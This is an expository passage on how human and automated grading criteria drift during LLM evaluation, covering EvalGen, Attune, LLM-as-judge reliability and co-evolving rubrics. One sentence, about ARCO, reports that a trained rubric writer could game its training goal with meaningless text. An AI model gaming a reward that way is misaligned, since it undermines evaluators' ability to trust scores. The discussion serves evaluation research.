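Graders could also become stricter. As a developer fixes the worst problems, bad outputs become rarer, and experiments by Levari and colleagues suggest that people may then start to count milder faults as bad. The developer could remove most of the original faults and still see a disappointing pass rate.

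### A grader that seems to get worse

Suppose a developer grades 20 outputs, each with three entities, on whether the entities are proper nouns. In each batch of ten, five outputs have three proper nouns, three have two, and two have none. For the first ten, the developer fails any output with an entity that isn't a proper noun. After the tenth output, the developer decides that two out of three is enough to pass.

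EvalGen has two candidates. The strict grader fails an output for one wrong entity, and the lenient grader fails it only if most of the entities are wrong. Their alignment with the developer's grades is as follows:

| Grades used | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| First ten outputs | 100% | 57% |
| Last ten outputs | 77% | 100% |
| All 20, as first graded | 87% | 73% |
| All 20, after regrading the first ten | 77% | 100% |

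The strict grader's alignment falls from 100% to 77% between the two batches, although it grades both the same way. In the last ten outputs, it fails three of the eight that the developer now considers good, so *F* rises from 0 to 37.5%. Someone who saw only the alignment scores might look for a bug in the grader.

The pooled grades are more misleading. Given all 20 grades, EvalGen would choose the strict grader unless the limit on *F* was below 23%, even though the developer has abandoned the strict rule. Regrading the first ten outputs changes only three grades but reverses the choice. If the developer had grouped the outputs by kind, as in structured labeling, moving one group would change all three grades.

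To find out what changed, the developer can rerun the grader on the first ten outputs and personally regrade them without looking at the old grades. If the grader's verdicts are the same but the developer's are different, the developer's standard has changed. Graders can change too. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a change in the system from a change in its grader, produced grader shifts by replacing the grading model with a smaller one and by instructing the grader to choose the lower of two scores in borderline cases. If nobody records such a change, the outputs can appear to have become worse.

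### Error, discovery or context

Regrading the first ten outputs makes sense only if the new rule is better than the old one. The change could also be a mistake, or a temporary effect of the examples the developer has just seen.

There is good evidence that people's judgments vary without any improvement in their criteria. In a study by Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 63 scientists rated a research idea close to their own work and then rated it again, typically about three weeks later, without knowing beforehand that they would. The reliability of their overall scores was 0.59, where 1 means the repeated scores matched exactly. The researchers estimated that one person's score must change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to clearly exceed noise. The average score rose by only 0.44 points, which could be chance, and the weight the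 scientists gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. However, the researchers supplied the list of qualities, so the scientists could not add new ones the way EvalGen's users did.

Criteria can also become worse with practice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated language models' answers over three rounds. They relied on superficial signs of quality, such as length and the number of references, and merged several criteria into a few general impressions. A developer whose criteria drift like this should keep the original criteria and regrade the later outputs. If the changes are random, neither the early nor the late grade is better, so it makes more sense to average repeated grades than to choose between them.

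Other changes look more like discoveries. Chopra and colleagues built Attune, in which a language model compares records in pairs and derives scoring criteria from the comparisons for the user to edit. One of the eight experts who tested it, an emergency surgeon, was scoring the severity of patients' injuries and added age to the criteria while checking cases, because blood loss is more dangerous for a child than for an adult. The surgeon presumably already knew this and would have accepted the rule at the start. Here the later criterion should replace the earlier one, and all the early grades need checking.

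Sometimes a rating changes because the person learns more about the output itself. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people rate their conversations with chatbots and reconsider some of them after a related email arrived, about 44 hours later on average. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs of ratings and fell in 32 of those 40. One participant had confidently repeated a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy had been repealed. The later rating is clearly better, but the criterion probably didn't change, since the participant would have wanted accurate answers both times.

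The statistics in that study are also weaker than the counts suggest. Trust was the only one of the five qualities that changed significantly (*p* = 0.045), and that change would not be significant after correcting for five tests. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the reported *p*-value is 0.068. The test's usual approximation gives that *p*-value for just four values that all fall, so the calculation may have used far fewer independent values than the 71 pairs. Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim that the later rating is always correct, and their tool doesn't treat it that way.

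Third, the criterion may depend on recent examples. Levari and colleagues' experiments are the clearest evidence, and *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a similar but small effect with a more abstract category. When clear symptoms became rarer, participants began counting previously excluded symptoms as mental illness. The direction of the shift may depend on expertise. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while experts were more willing when they were common. A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction for the mix of outputs.

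The way EvalGen chooses outputs could have this effect, as active learning might. It alternates between suspicious and unsuspicious outputs, which can show the developer an unusually large share of bad ones. If it does have this effect, neither the early nor the late grades should take priority. The developer should regrade a random sample in shuffled order, so that the mix matches what users will see.

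When graders add a criterion for a new kind of failure, they have usually discovered something their old criteria didn't cover. A change in how strictly they apply an existing criterion is more suspect, because noise and recent examples can both cause it. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns made this second kind of change.

The intended use of the outputs can often determine which rule to apply. If a program will look up every extracted entity in an encyclopedia, one wrong entity may cause a failed search, so the strict rule is right even if the lenient one has come to seem reasonable. If a person will skim the list, two correct entities out of three may be enough. When the intended use doesn't decide the question, the developer has to compare the old and new grades and use judgment to choose between them.

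### What automatic graders hold fixed

A grader written in code applies the same test to every output. A language-model grader nearly does too, though its answers vary somewhat at random. Automatic grading therefore removes most drift within a run, but the test reflects the standard the developer held when grading the sample.

Zhang, Wang and Chen tried to measure how much is lost by fixing the standard in this way. After the first round of ratings, they tuned a language-model grader to match them and used it to pick new ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. But the repeated idea had gained 0.44 points between rounds, and after a correction for each scientist's own shift, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the first set (95% interval −0.77 to 0.45). Zhang, Wang and Chen conclude that the gains were temporary.

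That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The rise in the repeated idea's score may have been chance, and each scientist had only one such idea, so the correction adds a lot of noise. The interval is consistent with a modest real gain. No one in the second round rated ideas that an untuned grader had newly picked, so we can't tell from the study whether the tuning had stopped helping. It does show that a developer who compares scores from two dates without a repeated item can mistake more generous scoring for progress.

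When a criterion changes, the developer can rewrite the grading model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 medical conversations and responses fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so mistakes in the wording may explain some of the failures, but probably not most, because the researchers checked the criteria by hand. Stronger graders may do better.

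Small edits to a rubric, or written set of grading criteria, can also change a grader's behavior too much. *When Rubrics Backfire* studied edits that seemed to keep the rubric's meaning and passed the usual checks. Some of them reduced graders' accuracy on other kinds of task by as much as 27.9%. A developer who changes the criteria therefore needs to test the revised grader both on outputs that the old and new rules would grade differently and on outputs that the change should not affect. More detailed instructions tend to make a grader's scores steadier, according to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), but the grader can still be applying the wrong rule.

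Agreement among several automatic graders isn't enough to validate them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models that grade one another can become consistent while moving away from human judgment. In *Learning to Judge* (2026), language models applied their own rubrics consistently but agreed less with other models and with people.

Some researchers now change the criteria on purpose while a model trains. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that a fixed rubric can be too strict early in training, when every output gets a low score and the model has little to learn from. It proposes training a rubric writer alongside the model. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that a similar method beat fixed rubrics written by GPT-4.1 by an average of 2.0 points on eight benchmarks, and fixed rubrics from a smaller model by 2.9. The fixed rubrics came from prompting alone,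 while the new method also trained its rubric writer, so some of the gain may come from that training.

These rubrics change to suit the model's training, whether or not any person has changed their mind. *ARCO* (2026) penalizes the rubric writer for moving too far from its original language, because the writer could otherwise meet its training goal with meaningless text. Higher benchmark scores don't show that the revised criteria are closer to what a particular developer wants.

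Attune gives people more control over the criteria, but it may also influence their judgment. The eight experts quickly came to trust the criteria it derived. One, who was scoring student essays, liked having criteria at the start because without them "it is easy to be harsh for the first couple essays." Criteria based on the whole collection may well reduce that early harshness, but they may also stop people from working out their own. Chopra and colleagues warn that scores and rules can give a false sense of objectivity. Attune measures its accuracy against examples the user has scored, and those examples also become outdated if the user's standard changes.

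Automatic grading makes it cheaper to apply a changed standard. In a test by the research organization RAND, automatic graders' average errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points. The best one matched a small pilot group of nonexperts with a tiny fraction of the time and money. A developer can therefore run a revised grader on every stored output and compare old and new versions of the product under one standard.

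The human grades used to check the grader still need updating by hand. Zhang, Wang and Chen recommend repeating some items in every round of ratings. A developer could keep 30 varied outputs and grade them again whenever the criteria change. The developer should then calculate the grader's agreement score from only the new grades.
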